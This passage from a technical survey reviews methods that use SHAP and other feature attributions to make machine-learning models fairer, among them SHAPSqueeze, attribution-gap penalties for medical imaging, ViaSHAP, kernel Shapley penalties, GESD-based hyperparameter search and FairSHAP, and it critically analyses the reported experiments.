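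In the SHAPSqueeze method, the auditor's model is a linear regression of the scores on the protected attribute alone. At each training step, the program fits $\bar y=\beta a+\alpha$, where $\bar y$ is the score and the attribute $a$ is 0 or 1. The SHAP value of the attribute for person $i$ is then $\beta(a_i-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people with $a=1$. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these values, multiplied by a constant $C$ that makes its gradients about as large as those of the task loss.

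The SHAP values can be eliminated from this penalty. A regression on a single feature with two values has a slope equal to the difference between the two groups' mean scores, and $\sum_i(a_i-p)^2=Np(1-p)$ for $N$ people. So

$$R=C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta^2(a_i-p)^2=C\,N\,p(1-p)\,\beta^2 .$$

With 1,000 people, 30 per cent of them in the group with $a=1$, a gap of 0.14 in mean scores and $C=1$, the penalty is $1000\times0.21\times0.0196=4.1$. SHAPSqueeze is an outcome penalty written in terms of SHAP values. Hickey and colleagues expect it to reduce the demographic parity gap because it removes the linear dependence of the scores on the attribute. But it can miss unequal reasoning. In the loan example from the first section, suppose that men and women have the same distribution of income and debt, and that average income equals average debt. Then the two mean scores are equal for any $g$, and the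 penalty is zero no matter how much more heavily debt counts against women.

Using the auditor does make the method compatible with trees. Differentiating $R$ with respect to one person's score gives $2C\beta(a_i-p)$, or $2C$ times that person's SHAP value. In the example, this is 0.196 for everyone in the higher-scoring group and −0.084 for everyone else. XGBoost can fit its next tree to these derivatives, so the trees' splits don't have to be differentiable.

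Adding features to the auditor's regression would change what the penalty measures. If the regression also included income, $\beta$ would measure the difference in scores between men and women with the same income, and it would still be a smooth function of the scores. Hickey and colleagues mention this extension, but their experiments use only the protected attribute.

SHAPEnforce is their version for AdaBoost, an older boosting method that reweights the training data after every round so that the next small model concentrates on the mistakes of the last. It mixes the usual update with one based on SHAP values:

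$$\omega_i\leftarrow\omega_i\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,e^{\pm\alpha_m}+\lambda\,e^{P_i}\bigr].$$

The sign in the first term is positive for people the model misclassified, and $\alpha_m$ grows with the accuracy of the latest small model. The auditor now looks only at people with a favourable true label. For them, $P_i$ is the negative of the SHAP value of the protected attribute, and for everyone else it is zero. With a gap of 0.14 and the same 30 per cent share, the second term multiplies the weights of the disadvantaged group by 1.04 and those of the other group by 0.91. If the gap persists, these factors compound over the rounds.

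Raising $\lambda$ also weakens the ordinary boosting. If a small model has an error rate of 30 per cent, the usual update multiplies the weight of a misclassified person by 5.4 relative to someone classified correctly. At $\lambda=0.9$, that factor is only 1.2 for people with an unfavourable label. Some of SHAPEnforce's effect may therefore come from weaker boosting.

### What the auditor found

Hickey and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data, the Adult dataset and a commercial credit dataset in which people over 50 were the disadvantaged group. On the synthetic data, SHAPSqueeze with $\lambda=0.9$ cut $\beta$ from 0.404 to 0.142 and the demographic parity gap by about 0.35, while accuracy and AUC each fell by 0.04.

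The gains on Adult are partly due to the model making fewer positive predictions. At $\lambda=0.9$, accuracy had fallen to 0.80 and precision risen from 0.76 to 0.98. About 24 per cent of people in Adult earn more than 50,000 dollars, so these figures imply that the model identified only about a sixth of the high earners and gave a positive prediction to about 4 per cent of people. When the rates of positive predictions for two groups are both that low, they can't differ much.

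The credit results are an extreme case. With a decision threshold of 0.85 and $\lambda=0.9$, SHAPSqueeze pushed every score above the threshold, which removed all gaps in decisions. Accuracy rose from 0.744 to 0.837. For $\lambda$ above 0.6, SHAPEnforce pushed every score below its threshold. Milder settings gave more useful models. At $\lambda=0.7$, SHAPSqueeze had a parity gap of 0.035 and a $\beta$ of 0.014, while AUC fell by 0.06 and precision by 0.10.

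SHAPEnforce reduced $\beta$ by 63 per cent on the synthetic data, 84 per cent on Adult and 69 per cent on the credit data, though less steadily than SHAPSqueeze. All of these measurements concern outcomes or the auditor's regression. Hickey and colleagues didn't compare the boosted models' own SHAP values between groups, so the experiments don't show whether the models' reasoning became more alike.

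### Gaps that cancel

A neural network usually ends in a linear layer, so the linear formula applies to that layer. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) use this for medical images in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*. Their network turns an image into a list of $D$ numbers $z$, and the last layer computes the logit $s=w^\top z+b$. The attribution of internal dimension $k$ is $w_kz_k$.

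For each group $a$ and true label $y$, they compare the group's average with the average of everyone who has that label. Since the attributions add up to the logit (apart from the constant $b$), the gaps add up too:

$$\Delta^{\text{out}}_{a,y}=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\Delta^{\phi}_{a,y,k}.$$

The left side is the gap in average logits, and each term on the right is the gap in one attribution. Changing the baseline shifts both averages equally, so the gaps don't depend on it.

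The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If one dimension raises women's average logit by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.28, the output gap is only 0.02, although the attribution gaps total 0.58 in absolute value. Özbulak and colleagues define a cancellation ratio as one minus the ratio of the output gap to the total absolute attribution gap, which is 0.97 here. An outcome penalty has almost no output gap to reduce in such a network, so their loss adds a second penalty, the sum of the absolute attribution gaps divided by $D$. The forward pass already computes every $w_kz_k$, so this penalty takes almost no extra time, and it has a gradient through both the last layer and the rest of the network.

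The total attribution gap is easy to reduce without changing any patient's score, because internal dimensions have no fixed meaning. A network could merge the two dimensions in the example into one that carries their sum. The scores would stay the same, but the total attribution gap would drop from 0.58 to 0.02 and the cancellation ratio from 0.97 to 0. A dermatologist also couldn't check the reasoning by reading the attributions, since an internal dimension needn't correspond to the colour or border of a lesion. The objection to GCIG, Popoola and Sheppard's two-baseline penalty, also applies here. If malignant lesions are on average more advanced in one group, the penalty discourages the network from using signs of advanced disease, even if those signs are equally reliable in both groups.

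### 960 medical imaging models

Özbulak and colleagues tested the attribution penalty on two image datasets. HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions, with gender as the protected attribute. Harvard-GF contains retinal thickness maps for detecting glaucoma, with three racial groups. The researchers adapted a pretrained image network and combined the attribution penalty with each of three existing penalties on unequal error rates (MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd).

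They compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures the full range of trade-offs across each method's models. It is the area covered by the best combinations of balanced accuracy and equalised odds gap, measured from a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 1. A single model with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 covers $0.30\times0.90=0.27$. The table also gives the smallest equalised odds gap they found for each method with balanced accuracy no more than one percentage point below the ordinary network's best, and the total attribution gap and cancellation ratio at that point. The first number in each cell is for the outcome penalty alone, and the second is for both penalties.

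| Data and outcome penalty | Hypervolume | EO gap (%) | Attribution gap | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, MeanEodd | 0.245 → 0.262 | 5.52 → 4.20 | 0.427 → 0.178 | 0.735 → 0.347 |
| Skin, Fairret | 0.250 → 0.254 | 5.90 → 3.79 | 0.457 → 0.263 | 0.631 → 0.446 |
| Skin, DiffEodd | 0.234 → 0.258 | 5.99 → 3.67 | 0.376 → 0.216 | 0.775 → 0.440 |
| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 0.247 → 0.258 | 8.30 → 6.09 | 0.298 → 0.054 | 0.732 → 0.460 |
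| Glaucoma, Fairret | 0.250 → 0.255 | 8.34 → 7.17 | 0.292 → 0.098 | 0.680 → 0.291 |
| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 0.253 → 0.259 | 7.20 → 6.55 | 0.266 → 0.049 | 0.825 → 0.438 |

Hypervolume rose by between 1.49 and 10.57 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals above zero in all six comparisons. The equalised odds gaps shrank by between 9.0 and 38.7 per cent, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.40 percentage points.

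However, the combined methods had an advantage because they were tested with more settings. Özbulak and colleagues tried five weights for each outcome penalty and five for the attribution penalty, so each combination had 25 settings and each outcome penalty alone had five. (Including the ordinary network and the attribution penalty alone, there were 96 settings, each trained five times on each of two datasets, for a total of 960 models.) Adding models to a set cannot reduce its hypervolume, and the smallest gap among 25 models will usually be smaller than the smallest among five. They also used the test data to pick the models with the smallest gaps. The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the larger number of settings. Trying 25 weights for each outcome penalty alone would make the comparison fair.

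The skin lesion results give another reason to suspect selection. Multiplying the total attribution gap by one minus the cancellation ratio approximately gives the gap in average logits. On the skin data, this logit gap went from about 0.11 to 0.12 with MeanEodd, from 0.17 to 0.15 with Fairret and from 0.08 to 0.12 with DiffEodd. The error rates at those operating points became more equal even though the average scores mostly didn't. On the glaucoma data, the logit gap shrank with all three.

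### Correcting a model instead of retraining it

Contributions from ordinary tabular features can also cancel. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley and colleagues multiply each person's predicted probability by $1/p(a)$, with a minus sign for one of the groups, and compute Shapley values of the result. Averaged over everyone, these fairness Shapley values add up to the gap in mean predicted probabilities between the groups. For a linear model, each feature's share is its weight times the difference in the feature's average between the groups. When they made a network trained on Adult satisfy demographic parity, marital status and some other features still contributed, but the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset theirs.

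They also retrained a network on Adult to suppress only the protected attribute, with a penalty on the change in the network's output when sex flips. This is the quantity $|\Delta_\theta|$ from the discussion of trained explainers. The attribution of sex fell to zero, but the network made the same prediction as before for more than 98 per cent of people, and the parity gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The network relied on marital status and relationship instead of sex. A model can therefore score perfectly on Explanation Difference, the flipped-counterpart measure of Germino and colleagues, while its outcomes barely change.

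Their training method relies on the linearity of Shapley values. They freeze the existing model $f$ and train a second network to produce a correction $\delta_\theta$. Each feature's Shapley value for $f+\delta_\theta$ is the sum of its values for $f$ and $\delta_\theta$, so one can see which features caused the original unfairness and which the correction uses to remove it. The correction needs only the outputs of $f$, so $f$ can be a set of hand-written rules or a model on someone else's server.

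Begley and colleagues trained the corrections with existing methods for outcome fairness. On the Adult dataset, at a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02, a new network trained with an adversarial method reached 83.18 per cent accuracy, and a correction trained with the same method reached 83.14 per cent. Corrections were more stable under strict limits. At an equalised odds gap of at most 0.01, the new network made a constant prediction, with 75.43 per cent accuracy, while the correction reached 83.53 per cent.

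They didn't penalise attributions during training, but their setup makes it possible with little computation. The original model is frozen, so if the correction is added to its logit, the SHAP values of that logit never change. A program can compute them once, store them and add the correction's SHAP values at each step. The stored values would become wrong if the original model were also being trained, but here the gradient comes entirely from the correction. If the correction is linear, its SHAP values also take almost no computation.

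A single linear correction could cancel only a fixed bonus, though. It would need separate weights for men and women to undo the unequal treatment of debt in the loan example. Sex would then interact with income and with debt, but only in pairs, which exact enumeration handles easily. The method would still depend on accurate estimates of the original model's SHAP values, and it has not been tested yet.

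### Networks built around Shapley values

A network can also have an architecture that makes its Shapley values easy to compute. *Shapley Explanation Networks* builds a network from small modules that each take two to four features. Computing the exact Shapley values of a two-feature module takes four evaluations, as for $x_1x_2$ in the first section. The shallow version of the network adds up the modules' outputs, so its exact Shapley values are the sums of the modules' Shapley values. Adult's 14 features form 91 pairs, so a network with one module per pair needs 364 evaluations of very small modules, compared with 16,384 evaluations of a whole network.

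This design rules out interactions between more features than a module can take. Modules for pairs can represent the loan example, where sex interacts with income and with debt. They couldn't represent a model that counts debt more heavily only against women with low incomes, because that involves three features at once. The deep version allows such interactions by stacking layers of modules, so that each layer takes the previous layer's attributions as inputs. The attributions still add up to the prediction, but they are no longer exact Shapley values. On a breast cancer dataset, the deep network's average error was 0.0167, compared with 0.0001 for the shallow one and 0.0369 for KernelSHAP with 77 samples.

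The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on small datasets. On the breast cancer data, the shallow network reached 95.8 per cent and the deep one 95.9, while ordinary networks reached 96.6 and 97.1. A plain additive model reached 96.9 per cent and did best on a second dataset, about yeast proteins, so these tasks hardly need interactions between features. A synthetic test, meant to involve all 16 features at once, used as its target the product of 16 squared numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, plus noise. That product is never larger than about two ten-billionths, so the networks could learn only the noise.

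Wang and colleagues trained with penalties on the attributions. A penalty on their total size raised the sparsity of the breast cancer attributions from 0.209 to 0.841 and left accuracy at 96.0 per cent. A penalty on the largest attribution spread the attributions more evenly, with an accuracy of 95.7 per cent. So gradient descent can control Shapley values directly when the architecture provides them. Neither penalty compares groups, but replacing them with the distance $D$ would take only a few lines of code.

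*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* drops the limit on interactions, but no longer guarantees exact Shapley values. Its network, ViaSHAP, outputs one number per feature, and the prediction is their sum (passed through a sigmoid or similar function if necessary). A second loss term trains these numbers to approximate the Shapley values. It works like the FastSHAP loss, except that the same network serves as both the model and the explainer. The numbers equal the Shapley values if training finds the global minimum of this term, which it won't reach exactly in practice.

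Across 25 tabular datasets, the best version had the highest average rank on AUC, though its lead over XGBoost wasn't statistically significant. It used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Versions with ordinary layers ranked below all the other methods. The attributions were significantly closer to the true Shapley values than those of a separately trained FastSHAP explainer. In an ablation, giving the Shapley term more weight made the attributions more accurate without hurting predictions, up to very large weights.

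No fairness experiment has used ViaSHAP. Like an explainer trained on the EDiff loss, it could lower a fairness penalty by outputting equal attributions where the true ones differ. In the loan example with $g=1$, the true attributions are (2, −1) for the man and (3, −2) for the woman. If the network output (2, −1) for both, the scores would still be right and the fairness penalty would be zero. Only the Shapley term would penalize this, since revealing the woman's income alone raises her score by 3, not 2. Whether it prevented the false attributions would depend on the relative weights of the two terms, so one would have to check the finished model with an independent explainer.

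### Kernel methods

Kernel methods score a person by their similarity to the people in the training data:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\alpha$. Hiding features changes the similarities, but the score remains a linear function of $\alpha$, and so does every Shapley value. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *RKHS-SHAP*, use this to penalise the average squared Shapley value of a sensitive feature. If $K$ is the matrix of similarities between training people and $\zeta^\top\alpha$ lists the feature's Shapley values for all of them, then with a squared-error task loss the best weights are

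$$\alpha=\Bigl(K^2+\lambda_fK+\frac{\lambda_S}{n}\,\zeta\zeta^\top\Bigr)^{-1}Ky .$$

Here $y$ is the list of targets, $\lambda_f$ controls the smoothness of the model and $\lambda_S$ is the weight of the Shapley penalty. Training has no epochs, and $\zeta$ depends only on the data, so the program computes it once. This removes the main computational burden of SHAP penalties for neural networks. However, $K$ can be very large. For the Adult training set it has 1.5 billion entries, or 12 gigabytes, and solving the equation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people. Approximations can reduce both the memory and the time. Chau and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ from a sample of coalitions, so the Shapley values in the penalty are not quite exact.

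The paper's fairness test uses synthetic data with five features, two of which have a correlation of 0.9. The target is a weighted sum of the features, with a weight of 4 on $x_4$ and 10 on the sensitive feature $x_5$. The test compares two versions of the penalty. The interventional version fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, while the observational version fills them in given the known ones. The interventional version shrank the Shapley values of $x_5$ but not those of $x_4$, and the observational version shrank both.

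The reason is easy to work out for a linear model. Once the interventional penalty has driven the weight on $x_5$ to zero, the best remaining weight on $x_4$ is $4+0.9\times10=13$. The covariance between the score and the sensitive feature has then only fallen from 13.6 to 11.7. This is the takeover by proxies that Begley and colleagues found on Adult. The observational Shapley value of $x_5$, with correlation $\rho$ between the two features, is

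$$\phi_5=w_5x_5+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_4x_5-w_5x_4).$$

With $w_5=0$ and $w_4=13$, the Shapley value of feature 5 is still $5.85\,x_5$, so the penalty keeps pushing $w_4$ toward zero. For any nonzero correlation, the penalty reaches zero only when the model uses neither feature. Excluding a near-copy of the sensitive feature may be right, but a strong enough penalty would also exclude legitimate predictors that are only weakly correlated with it. The pressure on those predictors is slight, since it grows with $\rho^2$.

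Later methods avoid sampling coalitions if the kernel is a product of one factor per feature, as the common Gaussian kernel is. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) replaces the factor of a hidden feature with 1. For a Gaussian kernel, the hidden feature then counts as a perfect match with everyone in the training data, and the explainer needs no baseline rows. Suppose there is one training person, with $\alpha=1$ and factors of 0.5 for income and 0.8 for debt. The score is 1 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only income known, 0.8 with only debt known, and 0.4 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore −0.45 for income and −0.15 for debt. With $n$ training people and $d$ features, explaining one person takes on the order of $nd^2$ steps.

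*QuadraSHAP* obtains the same values from an integral. If feature $j$ multiplies the score by $u_j$ when it becomes known, then

$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt .$$

In the example, income again gets $-0.5\times0.9=-0.45$. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at a few points gives the exact integral, and seven points are enough for 14 features. The method also works with ordinary baseline rows and covers any model that is a sum of such products, including logistic regression when its output is expressed as odds. On a survival problem with 396,065 features, it computed exact attributions for one prediction in about five minutes. It took 0.36 seconds to compute them with an error guaranteed to be at most one millionth, not counting rounding.

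Both papers use these formulas to explain finished models. In a kernel model with a product kernel, either formula could replace the sampled coalitions in $\zeta$ and make the penalty of Chau and colleagues exact. The choice of what replaces a hidden feature would matter for fairness. Like the interventional version, setting a hidden feature's factor to 1 ignores correlations between features, so a penalty on the sensitive feature alone would not penalize its proxies.

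## What can be done without gradients?

Closed forms exist only for certain models. A more general approach is to compute the original explanations without differentiating them. A program can use them to rank trained models or to decide which training data to edit, while the training loss contains no attribution term.

### How GESD measures stability

The measure that Popoola and Sheppard call GESD (Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity) compares how much people's explanations move when their data change slightly. For each person $x$, it averages two attribution vectors into one explanation $E(x)$. One comes from SHAP and the other from LIME, an explainer that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single input. The program then makes $N$ perturbed copies of the person by adding random noise to the features and replacing some of them with a baseline value such as the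 average. It explains every copy and computes

$$S(x)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+\|E(x)-E(\tilde x_k)\|_1},\qquad \mathrm{GESD}=\bigl|\overline S_0-\overline S_1\bigr|,$$

where $\overline S_0$ and $\overline S_1$ are the two groups' averages. A stability of 1 means that the explanation didn't move at all.

In the loan example with $g=1$, the model gives income and debt weights of 2 and −1 for men and 3 and −2 for women. If we use only SHAP and only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average stability is 0.82 for men and 0.73 for women, so GESD is 0.08. If the weights were instead 2 and −1 for men and 1 and −2 for women, the noise would move both groups' explanations equally. GESD would then be zero, even though the model's decisions would depend mainly on income for men and mainly on debt for women.

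In *MESD*, which extends the measure to combinations of attributes such as race and sex, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) say they chose stability deliberately, because different people's explanations ought to differ. That is reasonable, but it means a low GESD doesn't show that the model makes predictions the same way for both groups. A high GESD doesn't prove that it makes them differently, either. In a linear model that doesn't use sex, for example, replacing a feature with its average changes the explanation more for people far from the average, so the group with more unusual values has less stable explanations.

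The choice of explainer also affects the result of a fairness test. On the recidivism data, Popoola and Sheppard tested whether the stability of explanations differed between groups, for a neural network and for a logistic regression. For the network, the p-value was 0.25 with SHAP, 0.008 with LIME and 0.002 with the average of the two. They take this as support for averaging. But for the logistic regression, the p-value was 0.01 with LIME alone and 0.27 with the average, so averaging hid a difference that appeared with LIME alone. The average also depends on the scales of the SHAP and LIME vectors. MESD avoids this problem by rescaling each vector first.

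### Searching over training settings

The GESD formula doesn't rule out a gradient, since LIME, like KernelSHAP, can work by regression on the model's scores. In practice, though, standard explainer packages return plain numbers without gradients. LIME may also report only a few selected features, and the selection can change abruptly. An explainer rewritten to provide gradients would still have to explain every perturbed copy again at each training step.

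Popoola and Sheppard instead treat training as a box with three dials: the learning rate (the size of each gradient step), the number of epochs, and the decision threshold. They turn the dials with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives:

1. Draw a population of random settings.
2. Train a network with each one and measure its AUC, demographic parity gap and GESD.
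3. Rank the candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.
4. Combine the settings of good candidates, change some of them at random, and train the new candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping the best candidates each time.

The result is a set of models that no other candidate dominates. To choose one, Popoola and Sheppard measure how far each model falls short of the best value on each objective. They weight these shortfalls (0.4 for AUC and 0.3 for each other objective) and pick the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

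Each candidate requires training a network and explaining its predictions for 100 people and all their copies. The paper gives neither the number of copies nor the number of candidates. With 20 copies per person, one candidate needs 2,100 SHAP explanations and 2,100 LIME explanations. At KernelSHAP's default settings for Adult, with 100 baseline rows, the SHAP part alone takes 436 million model evaluations, or about two and a half minutes by the earlier scaling. At that rate, searching 1,000 candidates would take 44 hours, compared with ten days for computing a KernelSHAP penalty in every epoch. An advantage of the search is that its sample of 100 people doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

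### Reweighing did as well on GESD

Popoola and Sheppard compared the search with three existing methods on four datasets. The most informative comparison is with reweighing, which weights the training examples to offset bias in the data and then fits a logistic regression. Each cell in the table lists the result for the search first, followed by the result for reweighing.

| Dataset | AUC | Demographic parity gap | GESD |
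|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Por | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Math | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.004 / 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.007 |

Reweighing computed no explanations during training, yet it matched the search on GESD for German credit and beat it on the other three datasets. On Math, reweighing was better on all three objectives. The search usually predicted better, and on German credit it dominated all three competing methods.

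The comparison mixes the method with the type of model, since the search trained neural networks and a logistic regression may have steadier explanations. The search had a lower GESD on all four datasets than the one other method that used a neural network. The differences are also small for a sample of 100 people. If stability scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group of 50 people, the difference between the averages of two equally treated groups has a standard deviation of 0.02 by chance alone. A search that tries many candidates will tend to pick those that scored well by chance.

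### What three dials can change

The threshold affects the parity gap but not AUC, and it doesn't affect GESD either if the explainers explain the score. In principle, then, the search could give any network a threshold that approves nobody, which would reduce the parity gap to zero without worsening the other two objectives. The selected models had gaps of 0.06 to 0.16, so the permitted range of thresholds probably ruled this out.

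That leaves the learning rate and the number of epochs to control GESD. Together they determine roughly how far training gets. A barely trained network has small attributions that hardly change, so its GESD is close to zero. Stopping early can therefore lower GESD, though it also lowers AUC somewhat. But if the data lead ordinary training to count debt more heavily against women, neither setting steers the network toward weighing debt equally for women and men. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their search has no step that reduces bias and plan to add one.

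Tuning can do more when it adjusts the right settings. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found tuning "surprisingly effective" against unfair outcomes and singled out the settings that control regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) reports an average fairness gain of 111 per cent, with a 6 per cent loss of performance, compared with tuning that ignores fairness. Neither result concerns explanations.

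The search in *MESD* adds two regularisation settings, and every method uses the same network. The search had the lowest MESD on all three datasets. On the recidivism data, the average stability of the four groups ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 after ordinary training and from 0.89 to 0.92 after the search. Flatter scores can't explain this improvement, because MESD rescales the attributions, but reliance on fewer features could. In 12 of 15 test folds, no other candidate or rival method dominated the search's model, compared with 7 folds for ordinary training. The search did best on Adult, but ordinary training and reweighing did slightly better on the recidivism data.

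An obvious next setting to tune is the weight $\lambda$ of a differentiable penalty. Training itself would then push the model towards fairness, because gradient descent would lower a surrogate such as the distance between input gradients. The outer search would choose $\lambda$ using the original measure, even if that measure is a p-value, and would need to evaluate this slow measure only once per candidate.

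### FairSHAP edits the data

*FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) uses Shapley values to edit the training data. It first trains an ordinary model $f$ and matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label. Using the matched person as the baseline, it then computes how much each feature contributes to the discriminative risk, Bian's name for the size of the change in score when the protected attribute flips. The Shapley values therefore measure contributions to unfairness rather than to the prediction. Wherever a feature's Shapley value is at least 0.05, the method replaces that feature's value with the matched person's. After doing this for both groups, it trains a new model on the edited data.

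In the loan example with $g=1$, the risk is the absolute difference between income and debt. Take a woman with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, matched with a man whose income and debt are both 1. Her risk is 2 and his is 0, and income accounts for the whole gap between their risks. FairSHAP therefore changes her income from 3 to 1 and keeps her label the same.

Bian proves that the edits lower the risk by the sum of the replaced features' Shapley values, apart from an error due to interactions. But the theorem is about how the original model treats the edited record. The practical value of the edits depends on how the new model treats applicants with unedited records, which only experiments can show. The bound on the interaction error also requires a smooth model, but the main experiments use XGBoost, whose scores change in steps.

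The table shows results averaged over five folds, with sex as the protected attribute. The parity columns compare ordinary training, training without the protected attribute, and FairSHAP.

| Dataset | Values edited | Risk, ordinary → FairSHAP | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, attribute removed | Parity gap, FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.56% | 0.079 → 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
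| COMPAS | 1.13% | 0.088 → 0.063 | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| Adult | 0.12% | 0.032 → 0.027 | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| Default | 0.04% | 0.023 → 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Removing the attribute brings the risk to exactly zero. It also gave a smaller parity gap than FairSHAP on COMPAS and Default, but a larger one on German credit and Adult.

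How much the Shapley values themselves help depends on the dataset. When Bian overwrote randomly chosen features with matched values, making about as many edits as FairSHAP, the risk on German credit was 0.064, compared with 0.024 for FairSHAP. On Adult, the risks were almost the same (0.028 and 0.027), although FairSHAP reduced the parity gap more. Bian doesn't compare the final models' attributions between groups, so we don't know whether the models' reasoning became more similar across groups.

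FairSHAP explains only the first model, so the computation is short even on a laptop processor:

| Estimator | German credit, time | German credit, risk | COMPAS, time | COMPAS, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 19 s | 0.024 | 40 s | 0.063 |
| Sampling | 224 s | 0.027 | 556 s | 0.062 |
| Permutation | 42 s | 0.024 | 382 s | 0.060 |

The slower estimators did not clearly improve fairness. FairSHAP also lowered the risk for two other models, a support vector machine and TabPFN, though usually by less than for XGBoost.

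### Does SHAP-guided regularisation have a gradient?

Saadallah's two SHAP penalties for LightGBM, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, target concentrated and stable attributions, not fairness. The entropy term converts each person's absolute SHAP values into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1 and computes $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is lowest when one feature's share is 1. The stability term averages the differences between people's SHAP values. Saadallah describes it as comparing similar people, but the formula includes every pair, so it also penalises different explanations for a rich applicant and a poor one.

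To fit its next tree to these penalties, LightGBM would need the derivative of the loss with respect to each person's score, but that derivative doesn't exist for the entropy term. Suppose income has a SHAP value of 0.6 and debt has 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If the next tree raises the score by 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.53 if the tree splits on income but rises to 0.64 if it splits on debt, so the score alone doesn't determine the penalty. SHAPSqueeze avoids this problem because its penalty depends only on the scores.

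As the method is described, no gradient passes through the SHAP values. The penalties could still influence the model through selection, for instance by determining when to stop adding trees. Using them to select the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ is less promising. Saadallah suggests choosing the values that minimise the combined loss, but neither penalty can be negative, so that criterion favours weights of zero. On the regression datasets, entropy fell from 1.17 to 1.12 and stability fell from 0.64 to 0.63, a similar pattern to that in classification.

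Trees do allow a real gradient if their structure stays fixed. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, keep a trained model $f$ and learn only the weights $\theta$ in

$$f_\theta(x)=f(x)-\theta\cdot w(x),$$

where $w(x)$ can contain the outputs of individual trees or the model's own attributions. Gradient descent never has to differentiate $f$. Their penalty compares the groups' distributions of scores, so it targets outcomes. But if $w$ contains the individual trees, the SHAP values of $f_\theta$ are weighted sums of the trees' SHAP values, which TreeSHAP can compute once and store. For 100 trees on the Adult training set, that is 55 million numbers, or about 220 megabytes. One could then train $\theta$ on the distance between matched people's exact SHAP values. This could only reweight existing trees, so it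 would help little if every useful tree also treated men and women differently.

### When to use these methods

For a small neural network, a gradient penalty is usually the better first choice because it adjusts every parameter directly and trains in seconds. Search and data editing make more sense for boosted trees, where explanations are fast to compute and gradients are not available, and for small datasets, where training hundreds of models is practical. In both cases, reweighing and removing the protected attribute are worth trying first.

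A model is harder to improve when someone else runs it and provides only its predictions. An auditor can compute its GESD but can't use the search or FairSHAP, because both need to retrain the model. The auditor can only adjust its scores afterwards, using the method of Franks and Miroshnikov or a learned correction. The audit also has limits. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations based only on a model's inputs and outputs can't certify procedural fairness, because an owner could build a model that behaves fairly on the artificial inputs an explainer sends and unfairly on real applicants. This argument depends on the auditor's inputs differing from the real ones. People who trained the model themselves have little reason to worry about this, but a bank that buys scores from a vendor can't rule it out with SHAP alone.

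## Does lowering the substitute make the model fairer?

Gradient descent can lower any of these surrogate losses, but that only helps if the original explanation measure also improves and the model then treats the groups more alike. Either improvement can happen without the other.

### Scoring with a different explainer

The evidence for a penalty is more convincing if the researchers score the finished model with an explainer they didn't use in training. If they use the same explainer for training and evaluation, a good score may only reflect a quirk of that explainer. The table compares four methods on this point.

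| Penalty | Attributions used in training | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Input gradients of matched pairs | SHAP with a permutation test | Better on all seven datasets |
| EDiff | FastSHAP on flipped copies | New FastSHAP explainer, plus GPF_FAE | Better on EDiff, mixed on GPF_FAE |
| GCIG | Integrated gradients, two baselines | The same measure | Better on all four datasets |
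| CEC | Integrated gradients, shared baseline | The same measure | Better on all four datasets |

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer, because they changed both the explainer and the statistic between training and evaluation. The evaluation statistic, GPF_FAE, barely changes when all the attributions shrink together, so flatter scores alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

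The results for EDiff are less consistent. Germino and colleagues also ranked their nine methods on GPF_FAE. The network trained on EDiff alone had the best average rank on EDiff (2.49) but the second worst on GPF_FAE (6.53). The three-part loss, which adds terms for F1 and demographic parity (SP), ranked best on GPF_FAE (4.02). Their ablation, reported as average ranks out of eight and sorted by EDiff, suggests a reason.

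| Training loss | EDiff | GPF_FAE |
|---|---|---|
| SP + EDiff | 2.08 | 5.05 |
| SP | 2.23 | 5.18 |
| EDiff | 3.82 | 5.75 |
| All three, growing subsamples | 4.54 | 3.51 |
| All three | 4.62 | 3.47 |
| F1 + EDiff | 5.32 | 4.66 |
| F1 + SP | 6.11 | 4.17 |
| F1 | 7.28 | 4.21 |

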